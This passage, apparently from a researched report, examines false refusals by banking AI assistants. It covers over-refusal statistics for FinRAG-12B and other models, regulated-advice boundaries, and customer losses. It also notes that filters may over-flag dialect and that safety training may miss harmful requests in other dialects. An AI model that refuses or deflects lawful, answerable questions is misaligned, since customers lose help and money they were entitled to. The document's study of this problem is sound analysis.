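Other attempts to train models to abstain have led them to refuse many questions they could have answered. One method, R-tuning, trains a model to indicate when it cannot answer from memory. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that R-tuning made over-refusal worse, because the models tended to refuse such questions even when a passage supplied the answer. Thakur and colleagues tested three models trained to abstain, and all three became more cautious but answered fewer of the answerable questions.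 For one of them, Trust-Align 3B, training raised correct abstention on unanswerable questions from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. FinRAG-12B's refusal examples at least tie the decision to the passages, which is what a bank wants.

### What the 12% refusal rate leaves out

The main test used 258 questions from three financial institutions. Each question came with five passages, and for some questions none of the passages contained the answer. The untuned Gemma model refused 4.3% of the questions, FinRAG-12B refused 12.0%, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, refused 20.2%. Katerenchuk and colleagues call Gemma's rate unsafe and GPT-4.1's over-refusal, and say their own model, FinRAG-12B, strikes a balance.

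The paper does not give the number of unanswerable questions, but we can estimate a minimum from a second experiment on the same 258 questions. The team trained versions of the model on different data and reported how many refusals were correct. The last column of this table is calculated from the reported percentages.

| Training data | Questions refused | Share of refusals that were correct | Questions wrongly refused |
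|---|---|---|---|
| External data only | 0.4% | 0% | 1 |
| Internal banking data only | 17.4% | 53% | 21 |
| Everything pooled | 46.5% | 39% | 73 |
| External first, then internal (staged) | 13.2% | 56% | 15 |

A model trained on all the data at once refused nearly half of the questions, usually wrongly. Training on the same data in stages cut the wrong refusals from 73 to 15, which is good evidence that the order of training can cause or prevent over-refusal.

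The staged model still refused 13.2% of the questions, and 44% of those refusals were wrong, so it wrongly refused about 5.8% of all questions. Because the test had so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.6% to 9.4%. At 5.8%, a bank that received 10,000 similar questions a day would refuse about 580 whose answers were in the passages.

The staged model declined 15 questions that it should have answered, and it answered at least 28 that it should have declined. The pooled model refused 120 questions, about 47 of them correctly, so at least that many of the 258 had no answer in the passages. The staged model correctly refused only 19. More refusal training would probably make it answer fewer unanswerable questions but decline more answerable ones. To reduce both errors, it would have to get better at judging whether a passage contains the answer.

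A perfect model would have refused at least 18% of the questions, which is closer to GPT-4.1's refusal rate than to FinRAG-12B's, but GPT-4.1 may still have refused the wrong ones. Its F1 on answerable questions, which combines the share of its answers that were correct with the share of questions it answered, was 0.900, compared with 0.936 for FinRAG-12B. The lower score suggests more false refusals, but the paper doesn't report the share of correct refusals for either model. The untuned model scored highest, at 0.964, because this F1 covers only answerable questions and so doesn't penalize inventing answers to the rest.

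All of these figures measure how the model judged passages that the researchers supplied. In a live system, search would sometimes miss the right passage, and a refusal that counts as correct in this test would then be a false refusal to the customer. The count also covers only "I don't know" and close variants, so it may miss soft refusals, as Katerenchuk and colleagues acknowledge.

The test set is private, so outsiders cannot check the labels, and it is weighted towards common retail questions. The authors also have a commercial interest. They did much of the work at Kasisto, a supplier of banking assistants. Backbase, which sells software to banks, later acquired Kasisto. The paper did pass peer review, and its table of training experiments shows the staged model's errors.

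### The credit-union deployment

Katerenchuk and colleagues also examined 3,297 randomly sampled queries from a large US credit union, a bank owned by its customers. The queries date from May to December 2025. An older production model handled 1,044 of them and FinRAG-12B handled 2,253. Both models used the same documents and search system.

| | Older model | FinRAG-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries resolved | 77.4% | 84.5% |
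| Queries unresolved | 20.7% | 13.7% |
| Satisfaction, all queries | 59.5% | 62.9% |
| Satisfaction when resolved | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Satisfaction when unresolved | 23.7% | 25.9% |

The rise in resolution is statistically significant, but the rise in overall satisfaction is not, and the data are compatible with any change in satisfaction from a fall of 2.5 points to a gain of 9.3. Customers were far more satisfied when the assistant resolved their query, at about 65% compared with 24%, which suggests that unanswered questions reduce customers' goodwill towards the bank. But about a third were dissatisfied even when their query counted as resolved. The paper equates resolution with avoiding escalation to a human but gives no precise definition, so the resolved group may include customers who gave up.

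The deployment can't show that a model trained to admit uncertainty resolves more queries than "systems built to always answer", although Backbase's press release *Banking AI trained to admit uncertainty resolves more customer queries* (2026) presents the result that way. It compared FinRAG-12B with the team's previous production model, which was built on Mistral 7B, a smaller model from 2023, and took about three times as long to complete a reply. The credit union's customers never used the untuned Gemma model, which had the low refusal rate of 4.3%. A newer base model, faster replies or better training on banking questions could each have raised the resolution rate without the refusal examples.

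It is also unclear how the credit union divided the queries between the two models. On a web page about the study, Katerenchuk and colleagues call it an A/B test, which normally means random assignment, but the paper doesn't describe any. If the credit union instead switched models partway through, some of the gain could have come from a change in what customers asked about, such as a run of easy questions after the switch.

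The paper gives no refusal rate for either model in production and no count of refusals that a reviewer judged wrong, so the rise in resolution does not show whether false refusals fell.

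## Refusals to avoid giving regulated advice

An assistant can find the right document and still refuse to answer because its response might count as regulated advice. Suppose a customer asks, "Should I pay off my card or save?" The bank knows both interest rates and the arithmetic is simple, but an assistant told to avoid advice may reply that it can't help with financial decisions. Whether that is a false refusal depends on what the law counts as regulated advice, and for this question the law allows a much fuller answer.

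### Information, guidance and advice

Information is a fact, such as a fee or an interest rate. Guidance explains the options or gives a general rule, and leaves the customer to apply it. Advice recommends a course of action, and only some advice is regulated.

In the UK, the Regulated Activities Order of 2001 lists the activities that need permission, and two are relevant to the customer's question. The first is advising on investments, which means advising someone on the merits of buying, selling or keeping a particular investment, such as a named fund. For most firms that already hold some kind of permission, this covers only personal recommendations, which the firm presents as suitable for the customer or bases on the customer's circumstances. The second is debt counselling, which includes advising a borrower about paying off a debt under a credit agreement. A cash savings account is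 not an investment for these purposes, and a lender doesn't need the debt-counselling permission to discuss its own loans.

US rules on financial advice depend on the product. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people paid to advise on securities, such as shares, bonds and funds, and largely exempts banks. Brokers, including those that banks own, must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a security. Whether a message counts as a recommendation depends on the facts, and the more closely it is tailored to one customer, the more likely it is to count. None of these rules apply to advice about paying off a credit card from a savings account. Many states license debt-management firms, but mostly those that negotiate with creditors or handle a borrower's payments for a fee.

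### Four replies to one question

Suppose the customer owes £2,000 on a card at 24% a year and has £3,000 in a savings account at 4%. Using the savings to clear the card would save about £480 in card interest over a year and lose about £80 in savings interest. The customer would be about £400 better off and still have £1,000 in savings. The table gives four replies from an assistant whose operator has no permission or licence to give advice.

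| Reply | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal: "I can't give financial advice." | Lawful under the advice rules | Lawful under the advice rules |
| Information: "Your card charges 24% a year. Your savings account pays 4%." | Lawful, because it only states facts | Lawful, for the same reason |
| Guidance: "A debt at 24% usually costs more than savings at 4% earn, so many people clear it first and keep some cash for emergencies." | Lawful, because it gives a general rule and names no investment | Lawful, because it recommends no security |
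| Personal recommendation: "Clear the card from your savings, then put £50 a month into the Global Growth fund." | Unlawful, because it combines debt advice with advice on a particular investment | Generally unlawful as to the fund, which is a security. The card needs no investment adviser's licence |

Different rules apply to a personal recommendation if the assistant leaves out the fund. "Clear the card from your savings and keep the other £1,000" is just as personal, and a British budgeting app would still need permission to give this debt advice. But if the same bank issued the card and holds the savings, its assistant could probably give this reply without permission for debt or investment advice, because the lender's exemption covers the card and the savings are cash. A blanket ban on personal recommendations would make the bank refuse a question that it may lawfully answer in full.

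The bank would still have to get the answer right. The assistant might not know that the customer has rent arrears or a second card at a higher rate. In the UK, the Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, whether or not the reply counts as advice. These are good reasons for the assistant to ask a question before answering, but they don't justify a refusal.

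### Why firms stay well back from the line

In the UK, giving regulated advice without authorisation is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, and the regulator can discipline an authorised firm that goes beyond its permissions. Refusing to answer a customer's question, by comparison, has few consequences that the firm can see.

The line between guidance and regulated advice is harder to hold in conversation. A lawyer can approve the fixed wording of a web page about debt and savings, but an LLM writes a new reply each time, and customers keep adding details. After the guidance in the table, the customer might write, "I've got three thousand saved and owe two. So should I?" A bare "yes" would turn the general rule into a personal recommendation. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), recommends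 that the regulator examine how the boundary works in conversational interfaces and where the gaps are. A bank's compliance team that has to write a rule before that work is finished has an obvious reason to keep the assistant well short of the boundary.

The easiest way to leave a margin around regulated advice is to ban a subject or a form of words. A rule against answering "should I" questions blocks those about the Global Growth fund, but it also blocks "Should I tell you before I travel?" A filter widened to catch investment advice may be no more precise, as Gehrmann and colleagues found with ShieldGemma.

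### Britain's advice gap

British firms had been withholding help for fear of giving regulated advice even where AI was not involved. In the foreword to the FCA's *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025), deputy chief executive Sarah Pritchard wrote that firms were wary of giving specific help or guidance "in case it crosses the boundary into advice". Many people could not afford full advice, and free guidance gave them limited support.

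Only 9% of UK adults received regulated advice about investments, pension saving or retirement planning in the 12 months to May 2024. The FCA estimates that the markets for advice and guidance underserve about 23 million people. Three quarters of people aged 45 or over with a defined contribution pension, whose value depends on what they pay in and how the investments perform, had no clear plan for taking the money. Forty-five percent of investors aged 18 to 34 had used social media for research.

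These figures show that few people get advice, but not how much of that is due to the boundary. Cost keeps some people away, and others have never thought about investing. The foreword does not estimate how much lawful guidance firms withheld, but it shows that even the regulator, which enforces the rules that made firms cautious, regarded their caution as a cause of the gap.

The FCA and the Treasury took up the problem in a joint Advice Guidance Boundary Review and published its first discussion paper in December 2023. The FCA proposed a new kind of service, targeted support, in consultations in December 2024 and June 2025, while the government prepared legislation to make it a separate regulated activity. The FCA published near-final rules on 11 December 2025, and its board made them final on 26 February 2026 with only minor changes. Applications for permission opened on 2 March, and the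 regime began on 6 April 2026.

### What targeted support permits

Targeted support allows an authorised firm to recommend a product or an action to a group of customers with a shared need, without assessing each person in depth. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Cheat sheet—FCA's new targeted support regime summary* (2025) divides the process into four steps. The firm:

1. identifies a situation in which customers could use help
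2. defines groups of customers in that situation, by common characteristics where relevant
3. prepares a ready-made suggestion for each group
4. checks that an individual customer fits a group, and delivers that group's suggestion.

A bank might, for example, define a group of customers who have kept more than £10,000 in cash for several years, have no expensive debts and don't expect to need the money soon. It could then suggest that everyone in the group move part of their cash into a particular investment account. Without the permission, a cautious bank would tell these customers only that investments can rise and fall in value.

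The suggestion must be suitable for the group when the firm gives it. The firm must tell the customer that this is targeted support and which characteristics the group shares. It must also review the results regularly, though it has no continuing duty to reassess each customer. According to the law firm CMS's *Targeted support*, a firm must stop if it knows that the suggestion may be unsuitable for the individual customer. This matters in a chat because a customer may mention a redundancy or a divorce halfway through.

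The rules also limit how finely a firm may divide its customers into groups. The firm must not define a group in the detail that an investment adviser would associate with a comprehensive look at someone's circumstances, because it would then in effect be giving individual advice.

The FCA estimates that firms could offer targeted support to at least 18 million people within a decade. The estimate doesn't cover how many will accept the support or benefit from it. The FCA plans to review the regime within two years of opening applications, looking at how many firms offer the support, how many customers use it and what kinds of suggestion they receive.

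The regime covers pensions and investments, so it changes little for the question about the card. A bank may suggest an investment account to people with spare cash, but the permission doesn't cover telling a customer how to deal with another lender's card. Mills points out that the same boundary problems exist in debt management, savings and mortgages. Questions about these subjects may be more common in everyday banking, and the reform has given firms no new reason to answer them.

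### Who has permission

Thirteen firms had applied for authorisation to offer targeted support by 1 July 2026, up from seven in March, according to figures obtained under freedom of information law and reported in Professional Adviser's *FCA reveals 13 firms applied for targeted support authorisation* (2026). The insurer Aviva received permission in June. Barclays received it in September and planned a "carefully controlled rollout", according to Professional Adviser's *Barclays receives targeted support authorisation* (2026). Professional Adviser's *NatWest gets targeted support regulatory approval* (2026) reports that NatWest received permission in November and describes a phased launch over the following months.

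Wraight (2026) reports in *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* that nineteen firms had permission to offer this service by 2 December 2026. It is too early to tell whether the service has reduced refusals, because the largest banks among the nineteen are still introducing it in stages.

On the same day, the FCA finalised a second reform that will make it easier for firms to give limited scope advice from 2 June 2027. This is a personal recommendation on one decision, such as how to invest a sum of savings. The firm will need only the information relevant to that decision and won't have to give the customer a detailed questionnaire about attitudes to risk. The advice must still be suitable. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides customers' complaints against firms, told firms that it would not generally treat a limited service as unfair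 if they had explained the limits clearly and followed the rules. But it will still judge each complaint individually, so Wraight's account suggests that some of the uncertainty that makes firms cautious will remain.

Limited scope advice is still regulated advice, so the change does not help an assistant whose operator lacks permission to give it. A bank with that permission will be able to answer some questions that it now refuses or passes to an adviser.

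### Whether AI may deliver it

An authorised firm can apparently deliver targeted support through AI. The savings app Plum obtained permission for the service in October 2026 through its investment business, Saveable, and plans to deliver it with AI, according to Professional Adviser's *Plum approved for targeted support as it eyes advice market* (2026). The permission belongs to the firm, which remains responsible for its software's answers to customers.

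Targeted support does not suit an LLM well, because its suggestions are designed for groups of customers and an LLM's main attraction is that it can adapt a reply to everything a customer has written. A cautious design would let the model ask questions, match the customer to a group and deliver the suggestion that staff had already approved. If the model tailored the suggestion to the customer's mortgage, children and retirement plans, it could be giving individual advice.

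Mills also contrasts recommendations for groups with the output of general-purpose AI, which may respond to one person's prompts and data. A blog post by the software supplier Aveni says the review calls on the FCA to monitor whether it could later adjust targeted support to let regulated firms use AI in a more individual way. The FCA has let firms including NatWest, Monzo and Santander test AI in live conditions with support from its specialists. Several of the early projects concern debt resolution and financial advice, according to RegTech Analyst's *FCA launches AI testing to boost financial advice tools*.

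The FCA's published view is that users of general-purpose chatbots are not receiving regulated advice. The solicitor Gareth Fatchett disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026). If the FCA is right, a bank's assistant may have to refuse a question about a named fund, while a general-purpose chatbot that the customer can easily turn to will answer it in detail. In July 2026, Mills recommended that the regulator review the use of these tools within three to six months, or by early January 2027 at the latest. The review could lead to new guidance, a request to the government to change the law, or no change.

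### How model developers draw the line

The companies that supply the underlying models have their own rules. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to provide information on legal, medical and financial questions without giving regulated advice, and to include short disclaimers that make their limits clear. A flat refusal would avoid regulated advice but would not provide the information. Under that rule, the assistant should give the guidance about the card, perhaps with a sentence recommending a debt adviser.

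OpenAI's usage policies bind the businesses and individuals who use its models. An earlier version prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it. The October 2025 version prohibits tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The newer test suits banking better because it depends on whether the law requires a licence, not whether the subject is money. Some users took the new wording to mean that ChatGPT would stop discussing law and health. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health work, replied that the model's behaviour had not changed.

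Anthropic puts more emphasis on the downsides of refusing. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 treats over-caution as a risk just as real as harm, and says unhelpfulness has downsides in most cases, even when it is justified. Anthropic wants Claude to give frank advice that fits a person's situation, and criticises defensive caution. A business that builds on Claude can restrict the topics it discusses, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. A bank may therefore forbid talk of investments, but a soft refusal that hides the restriction would go against the constitution.

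The constitution does not replace a licence, and Anthropic has stricter rules for businesses. Its 2025 usage policy treats investment advice to consumers as a high-risk use, so a qualified professional must review the output and the business must disclose that it uses AI. A bank that wants its assistant to recommend funds must satisfy both the regulator and its AI supplier. Neither company's rules require an assistant to refuse the question about the card. If an assistant built on one of these models refuses it, the bank's own instructions or filters are a more likely cause than the developer's policy.

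### State laws on chatbots and licensed professions

Some US states have begun to legislate limits on professional advice from chatbots. New York's Senate Bill S7263, introduced in 2025, would make a chatbot's operator liable for damages when the chatbot gives a substantive response, information or advice that would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give. It covers law, medicine, psychology, engineering and several other professions. Operators would remain liable even if they told users they were talking to a machine. Illinois went further for therapy in August 2025, banning AI therapy without a licensed professional and setting fines of up to $10,000 per violation. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids AI products from implying that they are licensed health professionals.

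None of these measures covers investment advisers or ordinary banking questions. They could still affect a bank's assistant in marginal cases, such as when an executor asks what a will means or a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit.

Critics argue that such liability will increase refusals. Under these laws, an operator can be sued for a bad answer but not for refusing to answer, and New York's bill would remove the protection that a disclaimer usually gives. In principle the bill doesn't restrict lawful information, because it uses the existing test of what an unlicensed person may do. But an operator can't have a lawyer check each reply, and the words "substantive response" and "information" encourage operators to refuse more than the bill requires. Those refusals would do the most harm to people who can't afford a professional.

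Supporters reply that licences exist because bad advice does harm, and that a company shouldn't escape a rule that binds a person just because it uses software. There is some evidence of that harm in finance. Debt advisers told Mills about people who had first consulted general-purpose AI, got incorrect information and then had to be steered back to a safer course. Mills does not report how often this happened, or how many people got correct help from the same tools and never needed an adviser.

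The critics' best evidence comes from Britain, where firms withheld guidance that the law allowed and the regulator, the FCA, eventually had to intervene. The FCA kept the licence requirement but created a permission for help that falls between general guidance and full advice, which suggests an answer to the supporters' concern. New York's bill, as introduced, has no comparable permission that an operator could apply for.

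## What a refused customer loses

How much a false refusal harms a customer depends on what they asked and what they do next. Some customers rephrase the question and get an answer a minute later. Others go through the same menu several times, wait for an employee, give up, or ask a general-purpose chatbot. The cases in this table are invented, but the sums are realistic.

| Request that the assistant refuses | What happens next | Loss |
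|---|---|---|
| "Are you open on Saturday?" | The customer looks it up | A minute |
| "My card payment is due today. How do I make it?" | The customer pays a day late | A $30 late fee |
| "Which documents do you still need for my refinancing?" | A $300,000 mortgage moves to a rate one percentage point lower two weeks late | About $115 in interest |
| "I can't keep up with my card payments." | The customer gives up for three months, though the bank would have suspended interest on a $2,000 debt at 24% | About $120 in interest |
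| "Someone is using my card." | The customer needs another hour to get the card frozen | Whatever the thief spends in that hour and the bank does not refund |

### The complaints behind the 2023 review

The best-known evidence of such losses is the CFPB's 2023 review, which drew on public complaints and the agency's own market research. The review popularised the term "doom loop" for a conversation in which the chatbot cannot solve the customer's problem and repeats itself without offering a way to reach a person.

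The cardholder whom a virtual assistant sent in circles on the due date expected a late fee and a mark on their credit file. The fee was the more immediate danger, since US lenders generally report a payment as late only when it is 30 days overdue. Another person had received a collection notice for a debt they said they did not owe, and the company's online chat kept telling them to log in, though they had no account. A third was trying to refinance a mortgage, but the lender could not open their credit report. The automated system reported that the file was unlocked, and for two weeks neither the customer nor the lender could reach anyone to find out what was wrong.

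In that last case the system answered, but it only repeated the record the customer was questioning. The CFPB describes the same problem with disputed transactions, where even a chatbot that recognises the dispute may only be able to read back the entry the customer says is wrong.

Complaints like these are good evidence of how a chat that fails to resolve a customer's problem can lead to a fee or a delay. They cannot show how often this happens, because nobody counted the losses that went unreported or the conversations that went well. They also give only the customer's side, often before the outcome was known. For example, the cardholder expected a late fee, but the complaint does not establish that the company charged one.

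The eight complaints quoted in the review are weak evidence about safety filters, because none clearly describes a filter rejecting a message. They date from June 2020 to January 2023, when most bank chatbots chose from a fixed set of replies. Two describe broken software, including a chat window that never got past its typing animation. In another, about a dispute that staff promised to open and never did, the "chat agents" may well have been human. An LLM would probably overcome many of these obstacles, but a customer who meets a false refusal and can't reach an employee is in much the same position as these people were.

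### Rephrasing, looping and waiting for a person

Surveys reach more people than complaints do, though none of the main ones includes a question specifically about refusals. Commonwealth's *Earning Trust with Every Interaction* (2025) reports on a national survey of 3,075 Americans in the summer of 2024. Commonwealth is a US nonprofit that works on financial security for people with low and moderate incomes. A research centre at the bank Capital One funded the study. The report's summary describes the respondents as chatbot users, although only 76% had ever used their own bank's chatbot.

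In the survey, 64% agreed that chatbots could usually help with what they were trying to do, and 43% found them generally "more frustrating than helpful". The figures total more than 100%, so some people must have agreed with both. Presumably they get what they need but find it a struggle. The CFPB cited a much worse figure, that 80% of people who used a chatbot came away more frustrated, but it came from a *Forbes* article about holiday customer service, not a survey of bank customers.

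Respondents worried more about getting no useful answer than about getting a false one. While 79% trusted the information from their bank's chatbot, 54% said their top concern was that it would not understand them, would understand but have no answer, or would take too much time or effort. The most common reason for trusting a chatbot less was that it gave generic replies. Commonwealth describes a customer who asks a specific question about a loan and gets a list of the bank's loans with links, which is a soft refusal. Crosman (2026) reports in *Consumers don't trust banks' chatbots. Can this be changed?* that experts think banks have work to do before customers find their chatbots credible. Commonwealth's figures suggest that banks would gain more credibility by making the answers more relevant than by making them more accurate.

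Many customers use the chatbot to reach a human. The most common use in the survey was to contact customer support, and 42% said that easy access to a human would increase their trust. In focus groups at Metro Credit Union, members described trying to bypass the chatbot when they doubted that it would understand them. Commonwealth ran another field test with Michigan State University Federal Credit Union, where employees took over about a quarter of chatbot conversations at some point. Some of those members had opened the chat only to reach an employee, so the figure doesn't measure how often the chatbot failed, but it does suggest that a refusal there often meant just a short wait.

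Whether customers prefer a chatbot to a person depends largely on what they want. Among 273 surveyed users of the Michigan chatbot, 72% preferred it to a person for finding information on the credit union's website, but only 15% did for financial advice or education. Deloitte (2025), however, surveyed 2,027 customers of US banks and found that 74% preferred a human even for simple, routine queries. They generally rated their experiences with chatbots as positive, but mostly for simple tasks. In a 2021 Deloitte survey, 82% of people who had used a chatbot to ask about a product said they would not do so again, and 46% said they would visit a branch instead. After a false refusal, those customers have to travel to a branch, if there is still one to visit.

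The most recent large survey, JD Power's *AI-Powered Virtual Assistants Struggle with Complex Tasks* (2026), covers 18,028 US bank and credit card customers between January and March 2026. It found that 28% of app customers used a virtual assistant. These customers gave their apps an average satisfaction score of 736 out of 1,000, 18 points above non-users' average. The assistants may not have caused the difference, because their users were also younger and more comfortable with technology.

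Satisfaction with the assistants dropped sharply when customers tried to solve a problem, dispute a charge or identify fraud. JD Power's Jennifer White blamed limited ways to reach a human, which she said trap people in "self-service loops". The press release does not give the size of the drop, and a low satisfaction score can result from a wrong or slow answer as easily as from a refusal. Still, delay does the most harm with these requests. A thief can keep spending while the customer rephrases a fraud report, and reporting late can increase the customer's legal liability for the loss.

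### Giving up

Customers who give up are hard to study because they stop contacting anyone. The best evidence concerns people with money worries and comes from a review of ten financial firms' websites, commissioned in autumn 2024 by the Lending Standards Board, a British body that oversees voluntary standards for lenders. The Board's *Online Support for Money Worries & Mental Health* (2025) warns that customers who meet a dead end online "may not seek support through other channels", but it does not estimate how many give up.

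The firms did best at having relevant content, with an average score of 79%, but scored only 70% for helping people take the next step, which was often a phone call. The charity Money and Mental Health, which carried out the review, has found that 41% of people with mental health problems find phone calls distressing. Many of these customers stop looking for help when they are told "Please call us about payment difficulties", even though a bank's staff may regard that message as a helpful referral.

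Some people choose an automated service because they don't want to talk to anyone. In the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, a survey of 5,026 UK consumers in April 2026, 31% of AI users agreed that more AI in everyday money management would spare them from discussing financial difficulties with another person. If the assistant refuses to discuss those difficulties, such a customer loses the only channel they were willing to use. They may miss a reduced payment plan, a pause in interest or a referral to free debt advice while the debt keeps growing.

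### When distress sets off a crisis script

A customer in debt might write, "I can't cope with these payments any more." A suicide-risk filter could flag this message and return only a helpline number. If the customer is in danger, the number is the most important part of the reply. But the customer also asked for help with payments, and leaving that out is a soft refusal. No published study appears to measure how often bank assistants do this, and the evidence on how people react comes from mental health research.

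*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) studied people who used chatbots during a mental health crisis. One respondent was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without ever calling one. Sixteen percent of respondents ended the same way. The researchers regard this as not as good as getting help, but still a sign that the immediate danger had eased. Many respondents were wary of services staffed by people, so referring them to one was unlikely to work. A clinician interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) thought that giving only a crisis number could make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them".

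A model can also fail a distressed customer when no filter is involved, by offering comfort instead of an answer. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) gives the example of someone who has just lost a job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A useful reply acknowledges the fear and tells the person to claim unemployment benefit today, work out their monthly spending and check their health insurance. A poor reply tells them to take time to process the news and lean on friends.

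To measure this, Ariel and Laban wrote 230 scenarios, put them to 18 models and scored 4,134 replies. Raters ignored every purely supportive sentence and judged whether the rest was still a proper answer. The main test used the 130 scenarios with a practical obstacle, half of which had a distressed user. Depending on the model, 0% to 37.7% of the replies had little or nothing useful left without the supportive sentences.

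More capable models failed in this way much less often, with a rank correlation of −0.71 between general ability and this kind of failure. A bank that picks a small model to save money therefore takes on more risk. Training also matters. In one family of open models, the failure rate on scenarios with both distress and an obstacle fell from 52.3% after training on example answers to 13.8% after further training on pairs of better and worse answers. Ariel and Laban tested the models without a system prompt, and a bank's own instructions could make replies more practical or more evasive.

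### Asking a general chatbot instead

A customer who gets no answer from the bank can ask ChatGPT or Gemini instead. In the survey for the FCA, 16% of consumers used AI for at least one personal finance task. Among consumers who had shopped for or used a financial product in the past year, 17% had used AI to help. The share was nearly half among those who had sought debt advice, but that group was small, so the figure is only a rough estimate.

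The survey shows that an alternative is readily available, and that people in debt, whom a cautious bank assistant is likely to refuse, use it more than most. It had no question about whether a bank had refused respondents first, so it cannot show how many turned to AI because of a refusal. Its questions also covered any "AI-enabled tool", which could include a bank's own.

Depending on the product, 62% to 80% of the British respondents compared the AI's answer with other sources and 14% to 25% followed its suggestion. JD Power's *Financially Stressed Canadians Expect Banks to Provide Guidance* (2026) reports a far higher figure for Canada, where 41% of AI users consult it for financial advice and 73% of those act on it. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because "acting on" advice could include ringing the bank about it and the British respondents could pick several answers.

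The quality of the advice is mixed. In 2026 the UK consumer organisation Which? put 15 common money questions to the free versions of five AI tools and marked the accuracy of each answer out of 20. Average accuracy ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. These are average marks, so a score of 58% does not mean that 42% of the answers were wrong.

Some of the mistakes could have cost a customer money. When asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that doesn't exist and Copilot quoted wrong rates. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. In an earlier test in November 2025, Which? asked AI assistants how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". An ISA is a tax-free savings account with an annual limit of £20,000. Neither ChatGPT nor Copilot pointed out the error, so a saver who trusted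 them could have paid in £5,000 over the limit.

Google fairly objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI said that its own tests with web search on had produced different results. The tools did well on some subjects, including tips for paying off debt, which was one of the three questions with the highest marks. A customer whose bank refuses to explain whether to pay off a credit card or save may therefore well get a sound explanation elsewhere.

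A refused customer loses more when the answer depends on the bank. A general chatbot has no record of whether this customer's dispute is open, and it can give this bank's transfer fee only if the bank has published it and the chatbot finds the right page. It cannot freeze a card unless the customer has given it access to the account, and 70% of consumers in the FCA survey said they would not give an AI real-time access to their banking data.

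A customer who goes elsewhere can also lose the right to complain. Someone who loses money because a British bank gave a wrong answer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but someone who gets bad investment advice from ChatGPT has no formal route for complaint. Only 40% of consumers knew this. Among those who used AI for personal finance, 41% believed they could complain to the provider, the ombudsman or both. A refusal can therefore protect the bank from liability, while the customer bears the risk of following worse advice from another source.

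The effects may last beyond the one question. *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, Citizens Advice's response to the Mills review consultation, reports that some clients do not believe the charity's advisers when they contradict a chatbot. Other clients had been harmed by acting on bad advice from an LLM, much as debt advisers told Mills. Citizens Advice gives no numbers either.

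### When refusing saves the customer money

A bank's assistant can make the same kinds of mistake as a general chatbot, and customers have more reason to believe it. If it wrongly tells a customer that there is no early repayment charge, and the charge is 3%, a customer who pays off a £150,000 mortgage loses £4,500 unless the bank agrees to put it right. Had the assistant said it didn't know, the customer would have lost only 20 minutes on the phone to the bank. The CFPB worried about wrong answers as much as about chatbots that leave customers without help, and warned that wrong answers could lead to improper fees, a worse product or default.

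A refusal can also stop a fraud. A customer might ask how to raise the transfer limit because a caller claiming to be from the bank has told them to move their savings to a safe account. An assistant that withholds the instructions and connects the customer to the fraud team could save all of the money. This is not a false refusal, because the assistant could not have answered safely, but a filter loose enough to allow every honest question about limits might also allow this one.

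Whether a wrong answer or a false refusal does more harm depends on the case. For the mortgage, guessing is far worse than refusing, provided the customer can reach someone who knows the answer. For the stolen card, a reply that freezes the card at once but is slightly wrong about the refund process does less harm than a polite refusal. Even a false refusal does little harm if an employee takes over within a minute.

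### Why the loss has no price

No published study appears to put a monetary value on the harm from false refusals in banking. To estimate it, a researcher would have to track refused customers' later calls, fees and fraud claims, and compare them with those of similar customers who got an answer. Banks hold most of these records, but the records would not include the losses of customers who went elsewhere or gave up.

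The CFPB cites savings to banks of about $0.70 for each interaction that a chatbot handles instead of a human. That figure comes from a July 2017 forecast by the market research firm Juniper Research, which predicted savings of $8 billion a year by 2022, and it leaves out the customer's losses. Even if the forecast is right, one $30 late fee equals the savings on about 43 conversations. The bank collects that fee, so a false refusal that causes a late payment can appear in its accounts as lower staffing costs and higher income.

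## Unequal refusals by dialect, language and stated identity

Two customers with the same problem can get different replies because they write differently. An assistant trained mostly on sentences like "Is this account free?" may mishandle "This account free?". The customer's language or a remark such as "I'm Muslim" can also change the reply.

Much of the research concerns African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Like any dialect, it has its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. For example, the grammar of both AAE and Singaporean English allows speakers to leave out "is". Researchers usually compare such dialects with standard English, the variety people learn to write at school.

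Several different faults can cause unequal treatment, and they don't all push in the same direction.

| Fault | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A filter treats dialect features as signs of toxicity | A harmless message gets a higher score because of its grammar | The assistant refuses a question it should answer |
| The model misunderstands the dialect | It takes a question about one account as a request to see all the bank's accounts | The customer gets a wrong answer or a soft refusal |
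| A stated identity makes the model more cautious | A mention of race resembles sensitive prompts from its safety training | The assistant refuses or asks needless questions |
| Developers did most of the safety training in standard English | The model refuses a harmful request in standard English but not in another variety | The assistant screens some customers less |

### Filters that react to dialect

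Researchers first found this problem in social media moderation. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) cites papers from 2017 and 2019 which reported that automatic moderation systems tended to flag African American English (AAE) as offensive. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises later studies, which found that grammar and word choice typical of AAE could change whether a classifier labelled a post as hate speech, even if the post never mentioned race.

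Kim and colleagues tested three text filters that guard image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful image descriptions from standard English into each of five dialects. Image generation is very different from banking, but these filters do the same job as an input guardrail.

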